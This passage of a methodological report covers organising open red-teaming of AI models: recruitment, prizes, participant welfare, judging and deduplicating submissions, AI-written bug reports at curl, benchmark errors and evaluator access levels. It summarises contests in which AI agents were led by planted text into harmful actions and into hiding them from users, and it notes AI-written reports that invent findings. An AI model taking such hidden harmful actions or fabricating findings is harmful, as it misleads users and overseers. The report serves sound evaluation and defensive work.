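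Dziemian and colleagues infer that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Persistence may also explain much of that influence. The top 50 also accounted for about 88 per cent of successes, so if the same people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried more. The grouping method favours individuals, because it automatically groups one person's slight variations on a single text but may not group texts in which two people express the same idea in different words.

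Even so, an organiser has good reason to recruit widely at first. If Gray Swan had admitted a random 100 of the 464 participants, the chance of missing all four of those individuals would have been about 38 per cent. If it had admitted half, the chance would have been about 6 per cent. A selection panel that looked for technical qualifications and turned away the lawyer from Melbourne might have done worse than chance.

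The organiser can then invite the best contributors to do longer work, as Humane Intelligence did after the NIST exercise and as Gray Swan does for paid testing projects. But ranking people by their successes doesn't select for local knowledge. For the library study, a bus driver who contributes one new argument and never returns may be as useful as someone who submits 500 letters. The programme should recruit people with local knowledge separately, through the library or local employers, and judge that part of the call by how many kinds of resident it reached.

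### Spreading effort across the tasks

When contributors choose freely, they tend to pick whatever is famous, easy or at the top of the list. In the competition published in March 2026, the organisers gave the 13 models different false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. The first model on the list was also the default, so each participant started with an effectively random model.

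Most models had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, but the number of attempts varied more because participants could change models whenever they liked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest to break, received about 19,600 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest, about 12,000. If equal effort on each model matters, the organiser has to assign models or limit attempts on each.

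Changes during a contest can also distort comparisons. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already developed methods on other models. Releasing new scenarios in weekly waves, as Gray Swan does, gives people a reason to come back, but new models should all enter at the start of a wave.

Random order can't prevent people from choosing the same task. If 20 contributors each pick one of 20 tasks at random, the expected number of tasks that nobody picks is

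20 × (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 7.2.

It takes 59 contributors to bring this number below one, and more if people prefer the easy tasks. A public register of claimed tasks solves the problem with far fewer people. The library programme's register might look like this, with invented entries:

| Task | Claimed by | Claim ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to shift workers | Contributor 14 | Day 7 | In progress |
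| Replies to worries about staff costs | Contributor 31 | Day 5 | 60 attempts, no success |
| Letters in Polish | Nobody | – | Open, fee doubled |
| Letters to parents of small children | Contributor 8 | Finished | Second person wanted to repeat the test |

Claims need an end date, because some people will reserve a task and forget it, and others may reserve several to keep rivals from taking them. A limit of two open claims per person reduces both problems. The register should also list failures with the number of attempts, so the next person can decide whether to continue or try something else. Doubling the fee for neglected tasks costs less than discovering in the final week that nobody has done them.

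A register for reserving topics is less suitable for an open-ended search. If 80 residents propose arguments for Sunday opening, the overlap between their lists helps to estimate how many arguments are still missing, and reserving topics would remove that overlap.

Sharing discoveries has a similar drawback, because ten reports of the same weakness may all come from one discovery. In the competition published in March 2026, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective approach and then reused it. But sharing during an event also gives beginners an example to follow and lets people improve on each other's work. The library programme could keep contributions private for the first week, count the distinct arguments, and then publish them for everyone to build on in the second.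 With a more dangerous subject, the organiser would first have to decide who may see them.

Several institutions often organise these events together. The UK and US government institutes coordinated the judging of the 2025 challenge. For the later contest, Anthropic proposed the idea, Meta helped build scenarios, the two institutes commented on the scoring, and Gray Swan hosted the event and wrote the report. This cooperation let the same participants test models from many companies under the same rules.

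It also gives companies influence over an examination of their own products. The report on DEF CON 2023 raised a similar concern because some of its authors worked for Cohere and Google, although they stated that their analysis was independent. The example programme can avoid the worst of this problem if no group writes the scoring rule for a task it will carry out.

### What prizes and credit reward

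Contributors look for what the organiser rewards, so the scoring sets their priorities even if the organiser doesn't intend it to. On the DEF CON board, showing bias earned 2.5 times as many points as producing a false claim, so a player who wanted to win would look for bias unless it took more than 2.5 times as long to find.

The table describes how common rewards are likely to work. The entries on gaming are mostly inferences from the incentives, because organisers rarely publish cases of gaming.

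| Reward | What it encourages | How people can game it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for the first finder | Speed, and searching in neglected places | Submitting a half-checked claim, or splitting one idea into several "firsts" | People with jobs, carers, and anyone who checks carefully |
| Leaderboard of successes | Persistence | Repeating one method with small changes | Someone who finds a single important problem |
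| Bounty for a complete success | Long and difficult work | Exploiting a loose definition, or hiding partial results from rivals | People who can't risk weeks without pay |
| Prize for the best report | Good evidence and explanation | Writing to suit the judges' tastes | People who write poorly in the judges' language |
| Flat fee | Participation by people who don't expect to win | Doing the minimum | People the organiser doesn't select |
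| Authorship or a certificate | Careful work by people who are building a career | Joining for the name and contributing little | People who need money or must stay anonymous |

The 2025 agent challenge divided its prize money among total successes, quantity, speed and first successes, and used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. This is better than a single ranking because someone who joins late can still win a prize. But most of these categories still favour people with plenty of time. Dziemian and colleagues observe that some participants may repeat the same strategy many times, which is a sensible way to climb a ranking by volume but teaches the organisers little.

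Prize money also looks less generous as an average, at about $86 per participant in both Gray Swan contests, and participants who won nothing worked for free. A bounty paid only for complete success shifts even more of the risk onto participants. Suppose the library programme offers $5,000 for the first complete campaign that measurably changes readers' opinions, and 25 equally able people each spend 40 hours on it. If one wins, the average pay is $5 an hour and the other 24 get nothing. The organiser may also learn nothing from those 24, because they have no reason to write up a campaign that only partly worked.

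Suppose instead that the programme has $10,000 for its open call. It could pay 80 residents $50 each for an hour of proposing and criticising arguments, spend $3,000 on neglected tasks in the register, and divide the remaining $3,000 among the most informative reports, including those of well-documented failures. The prizes would still attract specialists, but participants could also earn money in other ways.

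Credit tends to go to organisers. The statement of author contributions in the paper by Dziemian and colleagues lists what six organisations did but doesn't mention the participants. The paper describes the people behind the most widely effective attacks only as "four individual users". Some contributors may prefer anonymity, since an employer might dislike the hobby. The organiser could let people choose between a real name, an alias and no name when they register, and announce in advance which contributions earn authorship. In the library study, designing a test that appears in the main results could qualify, while submitting letters would earn a named acknowledgement.

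### Unpaid work and distress

Open exercises depend on a lot of unpaid labour. Gillespie and colleagues note that the DEF CON testers of 2023 were volunteers, and that AI companies have compensated some outside experts with publicity, free model use or the prospect of a job. Hackers paid through bounties still lack the security of employment, and Singh and colleagues describe their work as part of the gig economy. Gillespie and colleagues add that unpaid work takes a lot of effort to organise and has no obvious way to scale up. Their essay draws on earlier research into content moderation and related work, and includes no new measurements of red-teamers' pay or health.

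They are especially concerned about exercises that ask marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation, which can easily become exploitative. Organisers often want these people most, because they notice harms that others miss. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how such work affects them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT to express that prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

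Kim and colleagues gave participants the same psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose sharply, by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount, and participants became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their own group fell, though this drop was only just significant (p = 0.049). Self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

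Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. But 14 wanted more time for the task, and participants said that helping to protect others gave them a stronger sense of agency.

The study had no comparison group, so its results can't separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. It also measured people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the distress lasted. The effects could be worse in an open event. The researchers had warned applicants about the content and excluded seven people whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and afterwards they had a rest, a debriefing and information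 about free counselling.

Organisers who wait for people to ask for help may miss those who need it. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the claim that a red-teaming event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. Kim and colleagues recommended follow-up support to five participants they were worried about, though nobody in the study reported lasting distress. All five may have recovered quickly, but organisers who only counted requests for help would have counted none and missed the reactions during the session.

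Organisers can't watch each of the hundreds of people working from home on a platform, but they can warn them about the content, let them choose or refuse topics, and send everyone a short questionnaire before and after the work. A named person can then contact anyone whose answers are worrying. Letters about library hours will upset few people, but the programme would need these measures if it moved on to letters that exploit religious or ethnic tensions.

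How participants are paid also affects their welfare. Someone paid only for success has a reason to continue after the work becomes distressing, so tasks with upsetting material should pay a flat fee. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, whether or not the participant finished or succeeded.

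## Checking, deduplicating and ranking what comes in

When the library programme's open call closes, the organiser has several thousand submissions. Most are transcripts that supposedly show the model writing a usable letter for a certain kind of resident. Many are duplicates, some are worthless, and a few may be made up. The programme has only two campaigners to judge them, so it needs triage, which means sorting submissions by validity, novelty and severity so that the campaigners see the most important ones first.

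| Step | Question | Who or what answers it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Does the submission include the model version, prompts, settings, transcript and number of attempts? | A web form | Accepting a neat invention |
| Rerun | Does the same thing happen again? | Software | Treating one failed rerun as proof of a false claim |
| Automated judge | Does the output meet the written criteria? | A program, an AI model or both | Trusting scores that nobody has compared with human ratings |
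| Human review | Is the judge right, and does the result matter? | Two specialists working separately | Hiding their disagreements in an average |
| Removal of duplicates | Is this a new finding? | Software, then a person | Counting small variations as separate findings |
| Severity rating | How much harm could follow? | Specialists with past cases to compare | Copying the contributor's own rating |
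| Appeal | Was the decision wrong? | Someone who has not yet judged the case | Letting everyone appeal everything |

### Completeness and reruns

The completeness check is clerical, and software can do nearly all of it. The check should also require every report to come through one channel. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data on billions of devices, refuses security reports by email because its maintainers lose track of them. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

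A complete submission may still be false. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, analysed one such report in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The report named a function that doesn't exist and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happens. A submission form would have accepted it, but anyone who tried to reproduce the crash would have failed.

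Language models' answers vary, which makes reruns harder to interpret. In the competition whose results were published in March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models those attacks had originally beaten. Many failed the second time, but at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models, and results were similar for several models that were much easier to break.

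Selection explains part of this. Participants could try as often as they liked and submit only what had worked, so only about a quarter of their attempts became submissions. If a prompt works 5 per cent of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success. A single rerun of that prompt then has a 95 per cent chance of failing. The contributor has reported a real ability, but one that appears in only one run in 20.

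The organiser should therefore record how often a result recurs rather than pass or fail it on one rerun. Even ten reruns would miss the prompt that works 5 per cent of the time in about 60 per cent of cases, so "not reproduced in ten runs" is a more accurate label than "false". Dziemian and colleagues judged each attack only once per model because there were so many, and they acknowledge that repeated runs would give more stable results. The library programme could rerun every submission once and do ten reruns only for those that reach a reviewer.

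### How an automated judge works

Dziemian and colleagues used two kinds of automated check. A program matched the agent's recorded actions against a pattern to determine whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included whether the answer concealed what had happened. The answer had to clear a pass mark of 7 on every criterion. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the score.

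This division of work is sensible because records show whether an agent has marked an email as read, but judging whether its answer misleads the user requires interpretation. The organisers also removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the AI model scored it, which presumably made the score harder to manipulate.

The pass mark of 7 is less well supported, because the organisers based it on earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. The published totals don't show how many successes would fail at a mark of 8, or how many failures would pass at 6. An organiser can check this with little effort by counting successes at several marks and having people rate a sample near the boundary. The choice of mark matters little if the count barely changes, but if the count halves, readers should see both figures.

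In the library study, a program can check a letter's length and language and the opening hours it gives. An AI judge can then score whether a campaigner would send it. Campaigners should score a sample themselves, as in group A's pipeline, but the sample should come from actual submissions rather than examples written beforehand. People who receive live feedback may learn what the judge scores highly, so its error rate can be higher during a contest than in a trial.

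### From flagged submissions to valid ones

Suppose the library programme's judge receives 5,000 submissions, of which 10 per cent are valid. The judge accepts 90 per cent of the valid ones and rejects 95 per cent of the invalid ones.

| | Flagged as valid | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really valid | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Really invalid | 225 | 4,275 | 4,500 |
| Total | 675 | 4,325 | 5,000 |

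One in three submissions the judge flags is invalid, even though it classifies 94.5 per cent of all submissions correctly. Invalid submissions outnumber valid ones by nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If only 1 per cent of submissions were valid, the same judge would flag about 45 valid submissions and 248 invalid ones.

The organiser sees only the 675, or 13.5 per cent of the total. The true share can be recovered with a formula that *Comparison requires valid measurement* applies to attack success rates. If v is the valid share,

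flagged share = (share of valid ones caught × v) + (share of invalid ones wrongly flagged × (1 − v)).

With the figures above, 0.135 = 0.90v + 0.05(1 − v), so

v = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. If the programme estimates the 5 per cent false-alarm rate from 200 invalid submissions, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A rate of 2 per cent would give v = 13.1 per cent, and a rate of 8 per cent would give 6.7 per cent. The estimate of valid submissions would range from about 335 to 655, before allowing for any error in the 90 per cent.

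Human review of all 675 submissions that the judge accepted removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the 50 valid submissions that it dismissed. Reviewers can estimate how many valid submissions were missed by checking a random 400 of the 4,325 dismissals. If they find five valid ones, the judge has probably missed about 54 in total, though an estimate based on only five cases is rough.

The missed submissions may matter disproportionately, because the unusual ideas that an open call is meant to attract are the most likely to come from only one person. If the judge's errors were independent, it would miss every copy of a finding that three people submitted only once in a thousand times, but it would miss a finding that one person submitted one time in ten. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since a judge that undervalues letters in dialect may dismiss every copy of a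 good one.

### When reviewers disagree

Two campaigners separately reviewing all 675 flagged submissions, at ten minutes each, would need 225 hours in total. Reading all 5,000 would take them 1,667 hours. The judge saves most of the work, but the flagged submissions include the cases on which reasonable people disagree.

Suppose both campaigners rate the same 100 flagged letters. They both accept 60 and both reject 20. Campaigner A accepts another 15 that B rejects, and B accepts five that A rejects. They agree on 80 per cent, but two people who accept most letters would often agree by luck. A accepts 75 per cent and B accepts 65 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is

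0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575.

A common measure called Cohen's kappa gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The measure can mislead when nearly all the cases are alike. If the campaigners instead rated 100 dismissed letters, and both rejected 94, both accepted one and disagreed on five, they would agree on 95 per cent of the letters. Kappa would be only about 0.26, because two people who reject almost everything agree very often by chance. The report should therefore give the counts as well as kappa.

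The disagreement also affects the result. Of the flagged letters, 60 are valid if both campaigners must approve, and 80 are valid if one approval is enough. Publishing that range is more honest than having the campaigners talk until they agree and then reporting one number. The split of 15 to five suggests that A is more lenient, which discussing a few examples might correct.

Some disagreements come from an unclear definition of success instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that studies seldom state precisely what counts as success, and that nobody can say how accurate a judge is without that definition. If one campaigner rates whether the letter is well written and the other rates whether it would change a mind, adding reviewers won't settle the disagreement. The organiser has to rewrite the criterion and have both rate the letters again. If their ratings still differ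 under a clear definition, a third reader can decide, as in the Google DeepMind procedure that the programme borrowed for its second readers.

### Counting each finding once

The 450 valid submissions might contain only 60 distinct findings, an average of 7.5 submissions per finding. In that case, "The public sent 450 valid submissions, which contained 60 distinct findings" would give readers both figures, while "The public found 450 problems" would seriously exaggerate the result.

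Exact copies are easy to remove, and it makes sense to do so before spending money on reruns. In the March 2026 competition, the organisers computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a text, for each attack and removed repeats for the same model and scenario. But changing one comma changes the hash, so lightly edited copies escape the check. A later analysis found groups of nearly identical attacks in the cleaned data, the largest with 63 entries.

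For that analysis, Dziemian and colleagues turned each successful attack into an embedding and linked any two whose similarity was above 0.8. They counted attacks connected by a chain of links as one group. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, on the 2025 contest, used a similar method with a threshold of 0.9. Chaining can group attacks that have little in common, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C without A resembling C. A high threshold breaks such chains but misses more duplicates.

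People also have to decide which letters count as the same, because software can't. Two letters may argue in different words that Sunday opening would help shift workers, while others are almost identical except for the one sentence that makes a reader change sides. The programme could define a finding as one argument that works on one kind of resident, let software suggest groups, and have a campaigner confirm them. The campaigner should read at least two letters from each large group, in case the software has grouped an unusual letter with ordinary ones.

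The organiser should record how many duplicates it merges. If 30 people working independently found the same argument, it is probably easy to find, which matters for judging who could misuse it. This inference is weaker when contributors use AI. Stenberg attributes many of curl's duplicate reports to different people running the same tools, and such duplicates are weak evidence of how easily a person would find the flaw unaided.

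### Severity and appeals

Contributors are poor judges of the severity of their own findings. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that researchers almost never understate a problem. His team could quickly place more than 90 per cent of recent submissions below high on curl's scale of low, medium, high and critical. Reviewers should therefore give their own rating before they see the contributor's.

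A scale also needs examples. curl publishes guidelines, but its maintainers often look back at how they rated recent cases. The library programme has no past cases, so the campaigners could agree on three or four examples in week 1. A letter that annoys its readers might be rated low, one that sways a small group medium, and one that sways most readers and conceals its source high. If they later change the standard, they should re-rate earlier findings. curl has been raising its threshold for "low", which makes its confirmation rates from different months hard to compare.

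Appeals can recover some of the valid submissions that an automated judge dismissed. In the 2025 agent challenge, AI systems made the initial decisions and experts from the UK institute could review appeals. At curl, anyone can comment on a report while it is tagged for assessment (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). The team can reassess a report it has classed as an ordinary bug if someone makes a convincing argument.

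Without limits, appeals could take more time than the judge saved. Suppose contributors appeal 30 of the 50 wrong dismissals and a tenth of the correct ones. The programme would receive about 458 appeals, of which 30 should succeed. Limiting each person to two appeals and requiring a sentence on which criterion the judge misapplied would probably reduce the number considerably. Nobody appeals against a mistaken success, so the reviewers have to find those errors themselves.

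### Why success rates seldom compare

Two contests can report very different success rates because they count different things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent per user session. Counted per attempt, the rate is 3.4 per cent. In the March 2026 competition, 3.2 per cent of attempts and 12.8 per cent of submissions succeeded. The two rates per attempt are nearly the same, but comparing the first contest's rate per session with the second's rate per attempt would make agents seem to have become four times harder to break. Even the rates per attempt are only roughly comparable, because the contests used different models, scenarios and rules.

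The rule for what counts as a success also affects how models compare. In the later contest, about 16 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53 per cent of those also met the criteria for the visible answer, which gives the published success rate of 8.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24 per cent of the attempts that produced the harmful action also met those criteria. Under the full rule, the success rate against Gemini was 17 times that against Opus. It would have been roughly eight times as high if the organisers had counted the harmful action alone.

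*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates fairly. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be accurate. To illustrate a failure of the first condition, the paper examines a published claim that one attack method, with a success rate of 89 per cent, was better than another, with 31 per cent. The first method drew 392 answers to each request and counted a success if the best answer passed, while the second was judged on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

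The researchers also took 160 requests from another comparison, left them unaltered, and collected 50 answers to each from an older Llama model. At least one answer passed for 83 per cent of the requests. In the original comparison, the best specialised method had scored 88 per cent on that model, and many others had scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so these scores are not strictly comparable either, but the result suggests that much of the apparent success of some methods comes from making repeated attempts.

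The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same judge. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each give a harmful answer half the time, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. It catches 76 per cent of the harmful answers from system A and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones. For system B the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The measured rates are then

A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

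B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The two are equally safe, but B looks much less safe because the judge makes different mistakes on them. Something like this has happened in practice. An earlier study found that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive harmless way of answering for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

Organisers who want comparable rates should measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each type of contributor. They should also fix the number of attempts per task and keep a record of every attempt, because without it later researchers usually can't recalculate a rate under another definition. Organisers who only want to find examples of a failure don't need to do any of this or report a rate.

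### When the test itself is wrong

The answers a model is tested against may also be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of specialist questions gathered through an open call with prizes. In 2025 the research non-profit FutureHouse examined its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. The exam's reviewers had not been required to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. They could judge whether a question was clear and difficult, but often could not tell whether its answer was correct.

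The selection rule probably made this worse. Questions entered the exam only if leading AI models had failed them, and a model that answers correctly is marked as failing when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors send 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 to about 21 per cent. A capability programme that pays for tasks the model can't do would have the same problem.

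Paying specialists to write a test isn't enough to prevent errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned the FrontierMath problems from mathematicians and had other mathematicians review them. In June 2026 it issued a new version that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, and found faults in about 30 per cent of the tasks. Programming tasks are hard to review because automated tests decide whether a solution passes. A reviewer can confirm that the reference solution passes without noticing that the tests would reject another correct solution.

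Such errors usually make a model look less capable than it is. If 30 per cent of tasks reject every correct solution, a perfect model scores 70 per cent, and an analyst might treat the gap as a safety margin. Tests of safeguards can instead overstate risk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published set. Complying with one would clearly have broken the developer's rules, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. Some requests elsewhere in the set merely asked for advice on adult dating apps. A model that helpfully answers such requests gets a worse safety score.

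To catch these faults before the results appear, the library programme can ask someone who hasn't seen the answer key to do each task using only the instructions. It can also recheck any task on which several unrelated models give the same "wrong" answer, and pay for confirmed errors in the tests, just as it pays for findings about the model.

### Machine-written reports

AI systems have made it easy to write a report, but checking one still takes effort. curl started its bounty programme in April 2019, and by 2025 it was receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. The programme closed on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg described in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project also moved from HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, to GitHub. GitHub proved inadequate, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still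 without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

The invented reports then nearly disappeared. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16 per cent, at least as high as in 2024, but the number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level. This isn't good evidence that ending the payments worked, because AI tools were improving at the same time and people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The episode does show that unpaid reporters can also overwhelm a project.

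A plausible report takes longer to dismiss than an absurd one, so better reports didn't make the maintainers' job easier. Stenberg says each issue takes hours to days to assess. For a time in October, curl received about ten reports a day. If each took three hours, the small team would have 30 hours of work every day.

curl's experience also shows which defences are weak. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form. Reporters answered honestly three or four times, and then stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Asking about AI would be of little use now in any case, because by October 2026 every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved it, as Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, observed.

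**Required reproductions** work well against invented findings but poorly against trivial ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with material for reproducing them. On review, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it was meant to remove (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Thus 41 of the 45 reports identified a real bug, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability, as claimed. Similarly, a May scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team upheld one, according to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026).

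Many of the problems that AI tools find in curl arise only from combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A reproduction should therefore show the result under realistic conditions. For the library programme, the contributor should provide a transcript in which the model writes a clever letter, and also show that an amateur could have obtained the letter with the time and tools in the threat model.

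**Reputation** is useful when it rests on a record of accurate reports. The security company AISLE (2026) says that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August. The figure comes from a press release, but the release also quotes Stenberg praising the company's accuracy and the skilled people behind its tool. Anthropic is far better known, yet most of its 45 claims were overstated. An organiser should rank senders by the share of their past claims that reviewers upheld, not by fame. Newcomers such as the bus driver have no such record, so a good argument from one of them might never be read. To prevent this, the programme could reserve a fifth of its reviewing time for a random selection of newcomers' submissions.

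**Limits per person** shorten the queue without anyone having to judge quality. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* reports that after a rise in AI-assisted code changes, curl cut the number of proposed code changes each contributor may have open at once to two. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, but it doesn't cover security reports. It would fail wherever people can easily open extra accounts, so a programme that verifies identities before paying prizes can enforce a limit better. Such a programme should limit submissions awaiting review but not attempts, since the most persistent participants in the March 2026 competition also produced most of the successes.

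**Deposits** change the sender's calculation. If a valid submission earns R, a share q of someone's submissions is valid, and an invalid one forfeits a deposit D, sending a submission pays on average only if

D < qR / (1 − q).

With a reward of $100, a person whose submissions are valid 5 per cent of the time would expect to lose money if the deposit were above $5.26. For someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, that threshold is $150. A $10 deposit should therefore deter bulk senders and still leave careful ones with a comfortable expected gain. These figures are calculated, not observed, and they ignore people who can't spare $10 or don't trust the judge. If an automated judge dismissed one valid submission in ten, honest contributors would regularly lose deposits on valid work. The programme would have to refund the deposit on appeal and give any forfeited money to a third party,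 so that it doesn't profit from rejections. Where there is no reward, as at curl now, a deposit would make people risk money to help, with no chance of being paid.

None of these measures creates more reviewing time. The curl project took a break from security reports for all of July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw. An organiser with a fixed number of reviewers can instead pause submissions whenever the queue exceeds what the reviewers can read in a week, until they catch up.

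## Deciding who gets access, who sees results and who contains the tests

The curl project can discuss minor flaws in public because attackers gain little from them. The library programme has more to lose because it holds an unreleased model and may find a reliable way to hide who is behind a campaign. Before the work starts, the organiser has to decide how much of the model each contributor can use, who can read the results, and who will keep the model from acting outside the tests.

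### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply evaluators can examine a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them train the model on their own data. White-box access shows them all of the model's internal activity and lets them choose what the training optimises.

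These levels rank access by how much evaluators can learn, not by how much harm they could do. A helpful-only model with its filters off still counts as black-box access, although a malicious tester could use it to help with a cyberattack. "Without safeguards" is also ambiguous, because the model may still have its safety training. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the released product's filters and monitoring, but they kept their safety training and so could still refuse. An organiser should therefore record which filters are on, and whether the model has its trained refusals, separately from the depth of access.

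| Access | Question it can answer | Who could have it in the library programme |
|---|---|---|
| None; the contributor only sends in ideas | What have the tests missed? | Anyone |
| Public product, after release | What can an ordinary user get with every safeguard on? | Anyone who follows the terms of use |
| Pre-release version with safeguards | Do the safeguards hold? | Contributors who have proved their identity and accepted written rules |
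| Version without filters or trained refusals | Does the model have the ability at all? | Dedicated teams and pipelines, in a closed environment |
| Further training and output probabilities | How far could a skilled actor raise the ability? | One or two named people, working on the developer's servers |
| Full view of the internals | Does a poor result conceal an ability? | An outside specialist institute, if the developer agrees |

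The first row applies to the 80 residents who propose arguments for Sunday opening. They don't need accounts, because they can send their arguments in on a form and group A can try them on the model. The public product is more useful for studying safeguards than abilities, and its usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials for a reliable result.

Output probabilities are most useful for rare answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chance that it writes one particular answer is the product of the chances of its tokens:

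P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the answer has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate this directly, while one who sees only answers would have to collect about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. The calculation suits fixed answers, such as a choice in a written test, but is much less useful for letters, because a model can phrase the same argument in many ways.

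Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, evaluators may be able to work out parts of a model's structure from its output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage such risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, limiting each person to the access their job requires, and logging what everyone does. They base their access levels on earlier literature, company reports and discussions with experts, not on measurements of how much each level improves results. Group K should therefore ask for deeper access only when it has a test that needs it.

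Developers can easily share some useful information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions they give a model), which can show whether a refusal comes from an instruction or from a lack of ability. Assurances are even easier to give but harder to check. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but an outsider would need those results to verify this.

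Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give them "appropriate" access, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can often find only obvious problems in one to three weeks. Permission to train the model would be of little use to a team that had no time to do it. A longer window also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release.

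To simplify negotiations, Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and amount of information into three packages. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for models with significant new abilities, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the evaluation.

### Permission to test

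A contributor who can open an account may not have permission to test the model. Many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from testing their models, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). A company can also end a test without a lawsuit by banning the account.

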